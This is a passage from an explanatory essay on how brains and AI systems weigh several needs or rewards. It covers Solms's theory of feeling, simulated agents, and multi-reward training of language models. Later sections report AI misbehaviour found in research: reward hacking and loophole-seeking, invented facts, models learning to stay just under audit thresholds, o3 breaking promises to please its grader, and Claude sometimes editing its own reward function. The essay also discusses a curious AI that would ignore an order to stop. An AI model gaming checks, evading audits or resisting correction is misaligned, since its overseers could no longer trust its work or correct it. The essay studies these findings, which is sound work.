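Comparing news about gains with news about losses can help separate curiosity from savouring, since few people savour a loss. *Curiosity or savouring?* reports four experiments that did this, using lotteries that people could not influence. In three, people said how curious they were about the outcome, and the fourth measured whether they would wait to find out. Both uncertainty and the prospect of gain or loss affected how much people wanted to know. Savouring may therefore be part of the reason, but the effect of uncertainty is what we would expect if people also value information for itself.

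People are also drawn to novelty when it has nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) made some options more familiar than others without changing what the options paid. Novelty still influenced people's choices, and the effect was associated with activity in the striatum, which also responds to rewards. The amount of activity predicted how much each person sought out novelty.

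Curiosity can even outweigh pain. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people who were supposed to entertain themselves with their own thoughts could also give themselves electric shocks. They had four types of shock to choose from, including one of random strength, and a large majority tried all four. Many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, in which they could try each strength before the thinking period began, as one would expect if curiosity was part of the reason. (A small number of people gave themselves hundreds of shocks, which is a lot of curiosity, and the researchers suspect that some were testing how much they could stand.)

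This is weaker evidence for a currency than it looks, because nobody measured how much pain people would accept for a given amount of information. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* tested hunger against pain more carefully, in fruit flies. The flies had to cross a zone with a 75-volt shock to reach food that they could smell from the other side. Flies starved for 24 hours spent more time in the shock and food zones than well-fed flies did. They also spent more time there than starved flies that smelled no food, so hunger alone didn't explain their willingness to risk the shock.

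Even this result fits a simple rule such as "ignore shocks if you are starving and can smell food". To find an exchange rate, a researcher would have to vary hunger and voltage together and see whether a slightly hungrier fly accepts a slightly stronger shock.

Different drives can also produce the same choice. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* simulates an agent that chooses between a left button, which never gives a reward, and a right button, which gives one half the time. An agent that wants only reward prefers the right button, and so does an agent that wants only information, because only the right button's outcome is uncertain. An agent averse to information tends to keep pressing whichever button it pressed first. An experiment that measures how curiosity trades off against reward therefore has to make the two favor different choices,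 as in experiments where birds give up food to learn the outcome early.

### Different signals at different stages

Dopamine neurons are the best-known candidates for a single reward signal in the brain. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how some of them fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward, and how their firing matches the prediction error that a reinforcement-learning agent uses to update its values. But it also reports that neurons in the same part of the brain fall into types that differ in their molecules, structure and function.

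Schultz (2010) reported in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to reward, risk, punishment and how physically striking a stimulus was. Reward affected the largest share of neurons and punishment the smallest. The response to reward also adjusted to how much rewards usually vary. A drink 1 unit larger than expected, when drinks usually vary by 1 unit, produces about the same response as a drink 10 units larger than expected when they usually vary by 10. This helps learning by keeping errors within a range that neurons can handle. But because the same response can stand for different amounts of reward, the signal couldn't serve as a common scale of value without some record of how it had been adjusted.

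Another division is between wanting something and enjoying it. Kent Berridge argues that the brain handles the two separately, so an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* locates wanting in the ventral striatum and liking in regions that include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Sripada identifies the same two regions as the likely location of the common currency. If Berridge is right, a thing may have two values to an animal, one based on how much the animal will work for it and another on how much the animal will enjoy it.

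None of this has to conflict with the evidence for a single scale. Suppose a monkey chooses between fruit, worth 6 for hunger and 1 for curiosity, and a strange box, worth 1 for hunger and 5 for curiosity. The monkey takes the fruit because its total is 7 and the box's is 6. Recordings from neurons that handle hunger would show one scale, recordings from neurons that handle curiosity would show a second, and recordings from where the brain adds the two would show the common currency. Sripada's theory explicitly allows the brain to value each attribute of an option before combining them, and Shuster and Levy's results look like this arrangement.

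There would be a real conflict if the brain never formed a total. Researchers could test for this by checking whether a monkey's exchange rates are consistent. If it gives up two drops of juice for one bit of information, and three nuts for one drop of juice, then it should give up about six nuts for one bit of information. (This assumes small amounts, since a monkey that has just eaten 50 nuts will value them differently.) If the rates were regularly inconsistent even under the same conditions, it would be hard to argue that they came from one scale.

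On the evidence so far, brains probably combine many values into something like a total for at least some choices. This makes them more like the agent with four modules, which learned about its needs separately and added up the values when it had to move, than like an agent that learned only a total. It doesn't make curiosity the source of the other values, because a brain can value fruit and information on the same scale without either being a means to the other.

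### Needs that differ in kind

Carruthers extends the idea of a common scale from choice to feeling. He regards valence as a single dimension on which all motives are compared. On this view, the same quality makes a drink attractive to a thirsty person and an unopened letter attractive to a curious one, and only the amount differs. Sripada more cautiously defines value by its effect on choice and says that its links with felt pleasure are complex and may depend on context.

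Mark Solms, who counts Panksepp's seven emotional systems as drives, thinks a single dimension leaves out most of what feelings are for. He starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps its needs within limits. According to *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021), moving away from a need's set-point feels bad and moving back feels good, which gives feelings their valence.

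Valence alone doesn't require consciousness, however, so something else has to explain why an animal feels its needs. A heating system also measures how far a room's temperature is from its set-point and acts to close the gap. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, says that thermostats are not conscious and that the human body regulates blood pressure without any feeling.

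Complex animals have many needs, and each has to be met separately. Solms asks us to imagine somebody whose thirst and sleepiness are both 8 out of 10. If the brain recorded only a "total need" of 16 out of 20, the person could reduce the total by sleeping and would eventually die of thirst. Solms concludes that the brain must treat needs as different categories, like height and weight, rather than as different amounts of one thing. Categories differ in quality, and he thinks this is why thirst feels different from fear or sleepiness.

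An animal also can't act on all its needs at once, so it has to rank them by urgency and opportunity. Solms places this ranking in the midbrain, where signals about all the needs converge. The animal feels the need that ranks first and deals with the others automatically. Someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it, and a person running for their life may wet themselves without thinking about it.

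Finally, feeling helps an animal choose when it has no ready-made response. A person trapped in an unfamiliar burning building can't know which way leads to air. But the feeling of suffocation gets stronger or weaker as they move, so they can tell whether they are going the right way before it is too late to turn back. In a familiar situation, a reflex or habit would be enough.

The argument about adding up needs is weaker than it seems. If the sleeper's total falls from 16 to 8, the remaining 8 is all thirst, so a person who kept trying to lower the total would drink next. The danger is that they might drink too late. Suppose thirst is at 9 and kills at 10, while tiredness is at 8. Sleeping would bring tiredness to 0 and thirst to 10, for a total of 10. Drinking would bring thirst down to 3 and leave tiredness at 8, for a total of 11. A person who chose the lower total would sleep and die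 of thirst.

But a designer could fix this while keeping a single number. The homeostatic formula from earlier can raise each shortage to the fourth power before adding them. Sleeping then leaves a total of 10,000 and drinking leaves 4,177, so the person drinks. Solms is right that a plain sum can be fatal, but this doesn't rule out every way of turning needs into one number.

Solms's later work partly accepts the idea of a single scale. In a footnote to *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) concede that any organism or machine must finally choose among its plans by a single criterion. They use expected free energy, the measure of future surprise that living things reduce, according to Friston's theory. But they insist that the agent calculate it from a model in which the needs remain distinct. This is very close to the view that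 brains value each attribute separately and then form a total, so Solms and the defenders of a common currency disagree less than their language suggests.

The step from separate categories to felt qualities is harder to accept. A medical chart keeps height and weight in separate columns, and nobody thinks the chart feels them. Solms would answer that a chart has no needs and makes no choices. That is fair, but it makes needs and choice the explanation for feeling. It is then unclear what the categories add beyond explaining why feelings, if there are any, come in different kinds.

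### What would an agent with one need feel?

Solms discusses the question most directly in PRISM's interview *Mark Solms* (2025). He describes valence on its own as "a single common currency", with no differences of quality. He also stresses that a system with feelings must have several conflicting needs, not just a reward function like those of reinforcement-learning agents.

Solms and colleagues define a feeling as a subjective state that has valence, has a quality of its own, and has taken priority over states the organism doesn't feel. An agent with one need could have a state with valence, but without other needs, that state would have nothing to differ from in quality or take priority over. By this definition, the agent wouldn't have feelings in the full sense, and might have only a sense of things getting better or worse.

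The burning building example, however, suggests that one need should be enough for feeling, if feeling exists to guide choices in unfamiliar situations. An animal that needed only oxygen would still have to find its way out, and registering whether the air was improving would help it as much as it helps an animal with twenty needs. The theory therefore doesn't clearly settle whether a one-need agent would feel anything. It does suggest that any feelings it had would vary only in how good or bad they were, and perhaps in arousal, which Solms and colleagues also include in their description of feeling.

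Solms calls SEEKING, the system closest to curiosity, our default affect. Because an animal can never perfectly predict how to meet its needs, it looks for uncertainty to resolve in advance, and it feels this as interest in the world. So curiosity serves the other needs, at least at first. A robot with only SEEKING would have an urge to prepare but no other needs to prepare for. A designer could make learning itself the robot's need, as in the curious robot, but that would be a different motive from the one Solms describes.

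### An artificial agent with three needs

Solms's team has been building an agent to test these ideas. It lives in a simulated grid world and must satisfy each of its three needs to "survive". According to PRISM's interview, the world also has four seasons, which change where the agent can find what it needs, and a hill from which it can look around to work out the season.

A program tracks the true state of the agent's body and surroundings but passes the agent only a limited set of signals. The agent must infer the state of its needs from these signals. It then prioritizes the need whose satisfaction would most increase its confidence that it will survive. It chooses a plan for that need, checks whether events turn out as expected, and adjusts the plan if necessary. Meanwhile, it handles the other two needs with fixed routines.

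In 2024, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness met in Kathmandu and voted informally on the most convincing test of whether an agent feels anything. They chose hedonic place preference. Many animals spend more time in a place where they have found food, which is easy to explain without feelings. But zebrafish also return to a place where they have received cocaine, morphine or nicotine. These drugs don't feed them, and evolution can't have prepared fish to look for them, so the natural explanation is that the fish like how the drugs feel.

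For the artificial agent, the equivalent of a drug is a false signal. The researchers would let the agent learn that certain signals reliably appear before a need is satisfied, then present those signals in a place where nothing satisfies it. They predict that the agent will be drawn to that place, prioritize that need while there, and keep coming back. Eventually the unmet need should grow large enough to override the misleading signals.

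This is only a prediction. Solms and colleagues describe what they call putative results and report no run of the test.

The researchers also doubt that passing the test would prove much. A critic could say that they had hijacked the agent's reward signal. Solms and colleagues reply that the same could be said of human addiction, and that it would be unreasonable to demand behaviour without a mechanism. But they accept that a machine without feelings could also pass if a faulty sensor registered the drug as food. They therefore base their case on the mechanism, arguing that the agent has a point of view that may differ from the facts, because it can only infer its own condition, and that its uncertainty about that condition gives it something to feel.

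This seems too easy to satisfy. A thermostat with an inaccurate thermometer also has a reading that differs from the actual temperature. A robot vacuum cleaner with noisy sensors also has uncertainty about its position, and it changes its route in response. Solms's agent differs in that its uncertainty concerns its own survival and several competing needs. These are real differences in what the program calculates, but they don't settle whether such a calculation is ever felt.

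Solms and colleagues give one reason to think that affect is special. Swapping two people's experiences of red and green might not change their behavior, but swapping a person's pleasure and pain would soon lead them to make fatal choices. They concede, however, that this shows only that conscious affects have to fit their function, not that whatever performs the function is conscious.

Anil Seth, who defended the free energy approach against the dark-room problem, rejects the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, though it allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Solms and colleagues think their agent moves in that direction because it has needs of its own. Yet its hunger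 is a number in one program that another program tries to infer. When the agent "dies", the researchers can restart it, and it will run exactly as before.

### Novelty and affect in one agent

Another recent agent has a simpler body but a more complete set of experiments. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) compares three versions of it that differ only in their internal machinery. The first follows simple scripts that link sensing to action. The second adds a feedback loop that makes a sensation last after its cause has gone, an idea from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory of sentience. The third also has a model of its bodily resources, a valence signal that shows how close they are to their set-point, and an arousal signal. None of them learns its behaviour.

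In one test, the agent could take a scenic route or an equally safe dull one. Sanyal made one route familiar, then gave the agent a bonus for novelty. The two versions without affect took the scenic route 7 percentage points more often when the dull route was familiar than when the scenic route was. With affect, the difference was only 1 point, so the agent kept choosing the scenic route even when it was familiar.

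The first figure is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from −2 to 16 points and so includes zero. The second is less surprising than it seems, because scenery directly benefits the affective agent's bodily resources, while the other versions get nothing pleasant from it. At the junction, the affective agent predicts a valence of 0.91 and an arousal of 0.24 for the scenic turn, compared with 0.88 and 0.32 for the dull one. Its decision rule multiplies valence by 2 and arousal by −1.2. The scenic turn therefore gains 0.06 from valence and nearly 0.10 from arousal, so the agent prefers it more because it is calming than because it is pleasant.

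Affect changed the agent's behaviour more clearly elsewhere. In a world without rewards, all three versions saw about the same number of different views, but the affective version stopped to look around about 31 times in 200 steps, compared with about once for the basic version. After a single contact with a hazard, the affective version kept planning cautious turns for about 90 steps, while the other two did so for 5. The second version's sensation also outlasted the contact, but it had too little influence on the agent's choices to make it cautious. Under the definition we started with, that sensation is not an affect, because an affect must move the agent to act.

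Sanyal does not claim that any version is conscious, and warns that it is easy to build behaviour that looks like a sign of consciousness. The agent is more useful as an example of how some of the three claims about motivation can hold without the others. Its novelty bonus is separate from its affect, which has two variables, valence and arousal. But it adds all of these, along with several other terms, into one score for each action. It also has only one bodily need, so by Solms's standard it would have nothing to prioritise.

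## What does this mean for training AI systems with one reward?

The AI systems that most people use are language models, programs that learn to predict text and then to write it. A model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and usually from examples of good answers. Rewards come later, when developers use reinforcement learning to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Developers want answers to be accurate, safe and brief, among other things, but the learning algorithm normally takes a single number as its reward. They therefore have to combine their aims into one number, as the designer of the summing robot did.

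### Scoring an answer

As of 2026, the number usually comes from preferences, checkable answers, written criteria or some mix of these.

To use preferences, developers ask people, or another AI system, to compare two answers to the same prompt. They then train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r$, to predict the choices. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

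$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $A$ leads by 1 point, 73% of judges should prefer it, and if it leads by 2 points, 88% should. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) traces dedicated reward models for text to work in 2018, which led to a 2020 system for summarising documents.

A single reward score can hide disagreement among judges. If half of them strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half a gentle one, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if none of them had a preference.

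A program can check some answers, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. For work that a program can't check, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model grade each answer against it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is one example.

When there are several scores, developers usually just add them up, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. The total often goes into a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the method compares each answer's total $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

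$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose a model writes two answers, scored on two criteria worth 1 point each. If the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the formula gives signals of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the signals don't change, so meeting both criteria counts no more than meeting one. This happens because the formula divides a gap twice as large by a standard deviation twice as large.

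Liu and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each reward separately and then add the results:

| Totals of the two answers | Add, then rescale | Rescale, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

(They also rescale the results across a whole batch of questions, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

In this example, the rescaling erases the difference between the totals 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation when training a small model to use software tools, but the model never learned the required format. With the ordinary method, 76.3% of its outputs had the right format, compared with 80.7% with separate rescaling. Average accuracy was also higher with separate rescaling, at 32.8% rather than 30.2%.

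Other losses come from the addition itself. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that if the scores are added first, the learning method can't distinguish between two answers with the same total, however different their scores on each criterion. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward that varies a lot can dominate the total, even when the designer gave the others substantial weights. If style scores run from 0 to 10 and safety scores are 0 or 1, a total with equal weights mostly measures style.

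Rescaling each reward separately gives them similar spreads, but this is also a choice of weights. Two style scores of 5.0 and 5.1 produce the same signals as scores of 0 and 10, so a trivial difference in style can count as much as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that rescaling is still implicit weighting, and that conflicting preferences still pull the same network in different directions. It proposes combining policies instead. If each policy served one reward, a user might be able to change the balance after training, much as the taxi company could with separate scores for punctuality and energy.

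### Priorities and limits

Liu and colleagues found that giving accuracy a larger weight than brevity in the reward doesn't reliably make a model prioritise accuracy. They trained models on maths problems with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Brevity was much easier to learn, so the models learned it first, and accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often one model ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

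With equal weights, a short wrong answer earns exactly as much as a long correct one. Few people would agree to that if someone asked them directly. Liu and colleagues therefore tried giving the point for brevity only when the answer was also correct, so that a short wrong answer earned nothing. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult maths competition, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

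| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate rescaling | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate rescaling, brevity counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward is still a single number when it updates the model, but it sets a priority that the reward weights had failed to set. A developer could treat safety the same way by giving no reward for helpfulness unless the answer passes a safety check.

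A conditional reward would partly meet the complaint in *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), which argues that optimising systems trade off values that should be firm limits. One of its examples is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Under a conditional reward, no amount of helpfulness within a single answer makes up for failing the check.

Across many answers, however, training can still accept some failures in exchange for more helpfulness. Suppose a cautious policy always passes the check and earns 0.8 for helpfulness. A bolder policy earns 0.9 when it passes but fails 5% of the time, so its average is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and training favours it. A further penalty of more than 1.1 per failure would reverse this. The developer could also set a maximum failure rate and have the training program raise the penalty whenever the model exceeds it. This treats safety as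 a constraint, like the foraging animal's limit on average risk, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

### When the score and the goal come apart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for every correct fact in an answer and half a point for every heading, because the better answers in its training data tended to have headings. A language model that can state ten relevant facts will at first improve its answers and raise its score by including more of them. Once it includes all ten, it can raise its score further only by adding headings, which don't improve the answer.

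Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured this effect. They trained small language models against reward models of similar size, and tracked quality separately with the average of two much larger reward models. If the training score rises by $\Delta z_p$ and measured quality by $\Delta z_g$, the share of the gain with no quality behind it is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

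In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600. By the end of training, it averaged between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of language model and reward model. Quality stopped improving but didn't collapse, probably because the training method penalised the models for moving too far from where they had started.

The larger reward models can be wrong too, although independent AI judges agreed with them about 85% of the time. Direct tests showed the damage more clearly. Wang and colleagues gave the language models questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things. Neither small reward model checked facts, but the one based on Qwen gave high scores to confident details. Language models trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The reward model based on Llama gave high scores to answers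 that seemed diligent, so language models trained on it learned to explain how one might look something up. They invented much less, but they also stopped answering ordinary factual questions. One left 98% of them unanswered, and its rate of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

Sycophancy hardly changed because the reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer repeated a user's mistake. A flaw in a reward therefore does most harm when it makes bad answers score higher than good ones. If both score the same, training leaves bad answers roughly as common as they were.

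Large commercial models also find loopholes in checkable rewards, which is usually called reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successes, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often, but says their methods have become more sophisticated. Models often search for another loophole after one is closed.

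### Would diminishing returns or set-points help?

If the trouble comes from pushing one score too far, a developer could make each further point add less to the reward. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores puts the first answer ahead, 10 to 9. Adding their square roots puts the second, more balanced answer ahead, about 4.2 to 4. A set-point is stricter because going past it lowers the reward, as with the hungry animal's third meal.

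Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models stay within such limits when the rules state them explicitly. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in four text-based tasks. Each model played every task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, it received the current numbers, the full history, and its reward for each objective, but not the total reward.

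Claude and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded at keeping a single level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. When they had to harvest a resource that grew back, neither settled into a steady harvest. Claude took too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and let the stock build up.

Models failed in much stranger ways when they had to maintain two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini had to keep both levels near 100. It began sensibly, then consumed more and more to raise the second level, which was already too high. At step 99 it chose to consume 325 units, and the level ended up 10,984 above its target. Under the task's formulas, it gained 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

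In the last task, the models divided 10 units per step between two stocks, each with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku left the second stock at 154 and put everything into the first, which reached 1,076. The last 10 units earned about 0.9 points there but would have earned about 6.3 in the second stock. The imbalance was also lowering its score by 460 points per step. A hint about balance in the instructions made such failures less common but didn't stop them.

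Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, or may have picked up a habit of maximising from training that adds rewards together, since a plain sum often favours putting everything into one objective. They propose training on rewards with diminishing returns or set-points instead. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because the models read about the rewards and were not trained on them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also don't report how often each failure occurred, and some runs went well throughout. The tests therefore show only that describing a balanced goal to these models was not always enough to make them pursue it.

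Set-points would probably help with some of the problems Wang and colleagues found. In one pairing, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training, and a reward that stopped rising after a sensible length would remove part of the incentive to write longer answers. But diminishing returns can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. If the score measures "honesty" by counting disclaimers, rewarding the square root of that count reduces the number of disclaimers without making the answers more honest.

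### More rewards, more loopholes

Adding a reward can correct a flaw if the new reward detects what the old one missed. Averaging Wang and colleagues' two reward models might partly cancel the opposite ways they score invented details. Averaging wouldn't help with sycophancy, because neither model detected it.

Every new reward can also have flaws. OpenAI added a reward to encourage a playful style in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward unintentionally tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality.

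Models can also learn to game the checks on a reward. Wang and colleagues found that random checks against the better measure of quality improved the models, and that frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. But when they checked only answers with suspicious scores, they found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold for a check, a first sign that the models were learning to avoid it.

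In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe how the people who define a reward often reward things they want only as a means to something else. For example, a judge may prefer answers with a list of sources because sources usually make an answer more reliable. Training on that preference rewards the list itself, so the model can earn reward for a list whether or not the sources support the answer. Splitting the reward into ten parts won't help if the designer has mistaken means for ends in several of them.

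As with the self-driving car, separate rewards still let people inspect trade-offs that a single preference score may hide. But a list of rewards doesn't show why the weights were chosen, and after rescaling, the written weights may not reflect how much each reward counts.

### Curiosity as a bonus

Researchers now also use several of the intrinsic rewards from earlier sections to train language models. A model rewarded only for correct answers may settle on one way of solving a problem and stop trying others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes exploration as the key to countering this loss of variety. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists researchers who have rewarded models for uncertainty, rarely tried outcomes, differences in meaning, and random network distillation errors.

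*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing an answer that it finds surprising. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the model gave token $o_t$ a probability $p(o_t)$, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(o_t)$$

An answer made of tokens with probability 0.5 has a bonus of about 0.7, while random text made of tokens with probability 0.001 has a bonus of about 6.9. The bonus alone would therefore draw the agent to gibberish, much as curiosity can draw an agent to a noisy television. To prevent this, the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. If that fraction is a quarter, surprise can add at most 0.25 to a correct answer that earns 1, and nothing to a wrong answer that earns 0.

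*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards unlikely steps in a chain of reasoning, with a penalty to stop a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds prediction error to a reward learned from preferences, to make the model's writing more varied.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* compares the network's internal activity for different answers to the same prompt. If seven answers use algebra and one uses geometry, the geometry answer probably produces unusual activity and earns a larger bonus. Another bonus rewards usefulness and draws on Schmidhuber's theory of learning as compression. Each bonus has a weight of only 0.1.

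These bonuses are meant to increase both variety and accuracy, but more variety doesn't always improve accuracy. Trying five different methods gives a model more chances to solve a hard problem, whereas writing the same correct proof in five styles only adds variety. Rewarding unlikely answers may also make the model less reliable when it has just one attempt, because such answers can be lucky guesses.

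None of this makes the model curious. The bonus is a small part of a total reward that still depends mostly on the task, and it applies only during training. A model could learn to write varied answers this way without having any drive to learn.

### Is reward what a trained model wants?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by AI safety researcher Alex Turner, discusses this gap between what earns a model reward and the model's goals. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimiser that earned reward for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce such agents.

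The policy gradient rule from the last section, which strengthens an action in proportion to the reward that followed, helps explain why. The reward determines how the robot changes, but the robot doesn't have to represent the reward or want it. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the robot went through a door because it wanted to see the next room, the reward strengthens that interest.

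OpenAI's reward for the playful style applied only when the model had the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. (Some of the later spread also came from using the model's own answers as training examples.) If the model had been pursuing only reward, it would have mentioned goblins only with the Nerdy personality. The reward seems to have given the model a habit that also appeared where it wasn't rewarded.

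Turner later added a note to the essay limiting its argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer known as Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that uses a model of the world to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward is literally aiming at reward.

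In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward hacking is not further evidence against his view. He says that a model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which doesn't show that it cares about the reward itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

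But Turner no longer assumes that an agent will develop other interests before it learns what reward is, the way children come to love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. Language models learn about reward from text before they receive any, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

Readers of that essay disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended. Another thought AI systems could plausibly care about literal reward, since many people would probably stimulate their own brains' reward systems if they could do it reliably.

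*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test part of this. A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its developers, as long as the grader and the developers reward the same things. So researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

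The experiments used versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend. As training went on, the models became more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded, while their response to conflicts between other authorities changed much less.

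This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader thinks. It doesn't meet Turner's definition, because finishing the task and pleasing the grader still went together even when the promises were broken most often. The test also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its network.

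If approval became a model's only final aim, the model would have one drive, even if its developers had trained it on the sum of ten rewards. Training on one reward can also leave a model with many motives, as evolution did with animals. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. The same model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary conversation but think about who will grade it when given a programming task.

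## Would a very capable AI driven only by curiosity be safe?

Elon Musk has proposed giving a future AI much the same motivation as the curious robot. When he launched the company xAI in July 2023, he said it would train its models to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected such an AI to be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He was thinking of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose motives would matter most when nobody could overrule it.

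### The case for a curious AI

When Musk announced a project called TruthGPT that April, he had argued that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out an interesting part of it, just as humans respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them (The Decoder, 2023). In July, according to CMSWire, he compared humanity with all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, and said that nobody had seen evidence of consciousness beyond Earth.

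Musk also had reasons for not giving the AI a moral goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critical essay by Scott Alexander, quotes him as saying that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to ask whose morality. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil double in the Super Mario games. The idea is that an AI with a precise concept of good behaviour also has a precise concept of the opposite, and a small disturbance could flip it from one to the other. Curiosity seems to avoid both problems, and people who disagree about morality might still accept an AI that only wanted to understand things. Musk was modest about the plan, which TechCentral quotes him calling "the best thing that I can come up with" for safety.

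Alexander sympathises with the worry about whose morality to use, but notes that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal and couldn't change it later. The owner of an obedient AI could tell it to try being curious, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI that was only curious would have no reason to obey the second order. Alexander also sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and he never saw this turn it into a Nazi. If the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon rocks to cities.

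Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed learning and compression as sources of reward, also thinks AIs will be interested in us. Musk expects that interest to last and lead AI to spare us, but Schmidhuber expects it to fade. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says AIs will be "super interested in us" until they understand life and civilisation. He expects them to then become more interested in one another and move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He thinks people will survive, as frogs have survived us, although he concedes that humans have exterminated many species by accident.

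For Musk's version to work, the AI has to turn out curious, find people interesting, and keep finding them interesting. It also has to protect what interests it, and to protect people's welfare as well as their existence.

### Could anyone make it curious?

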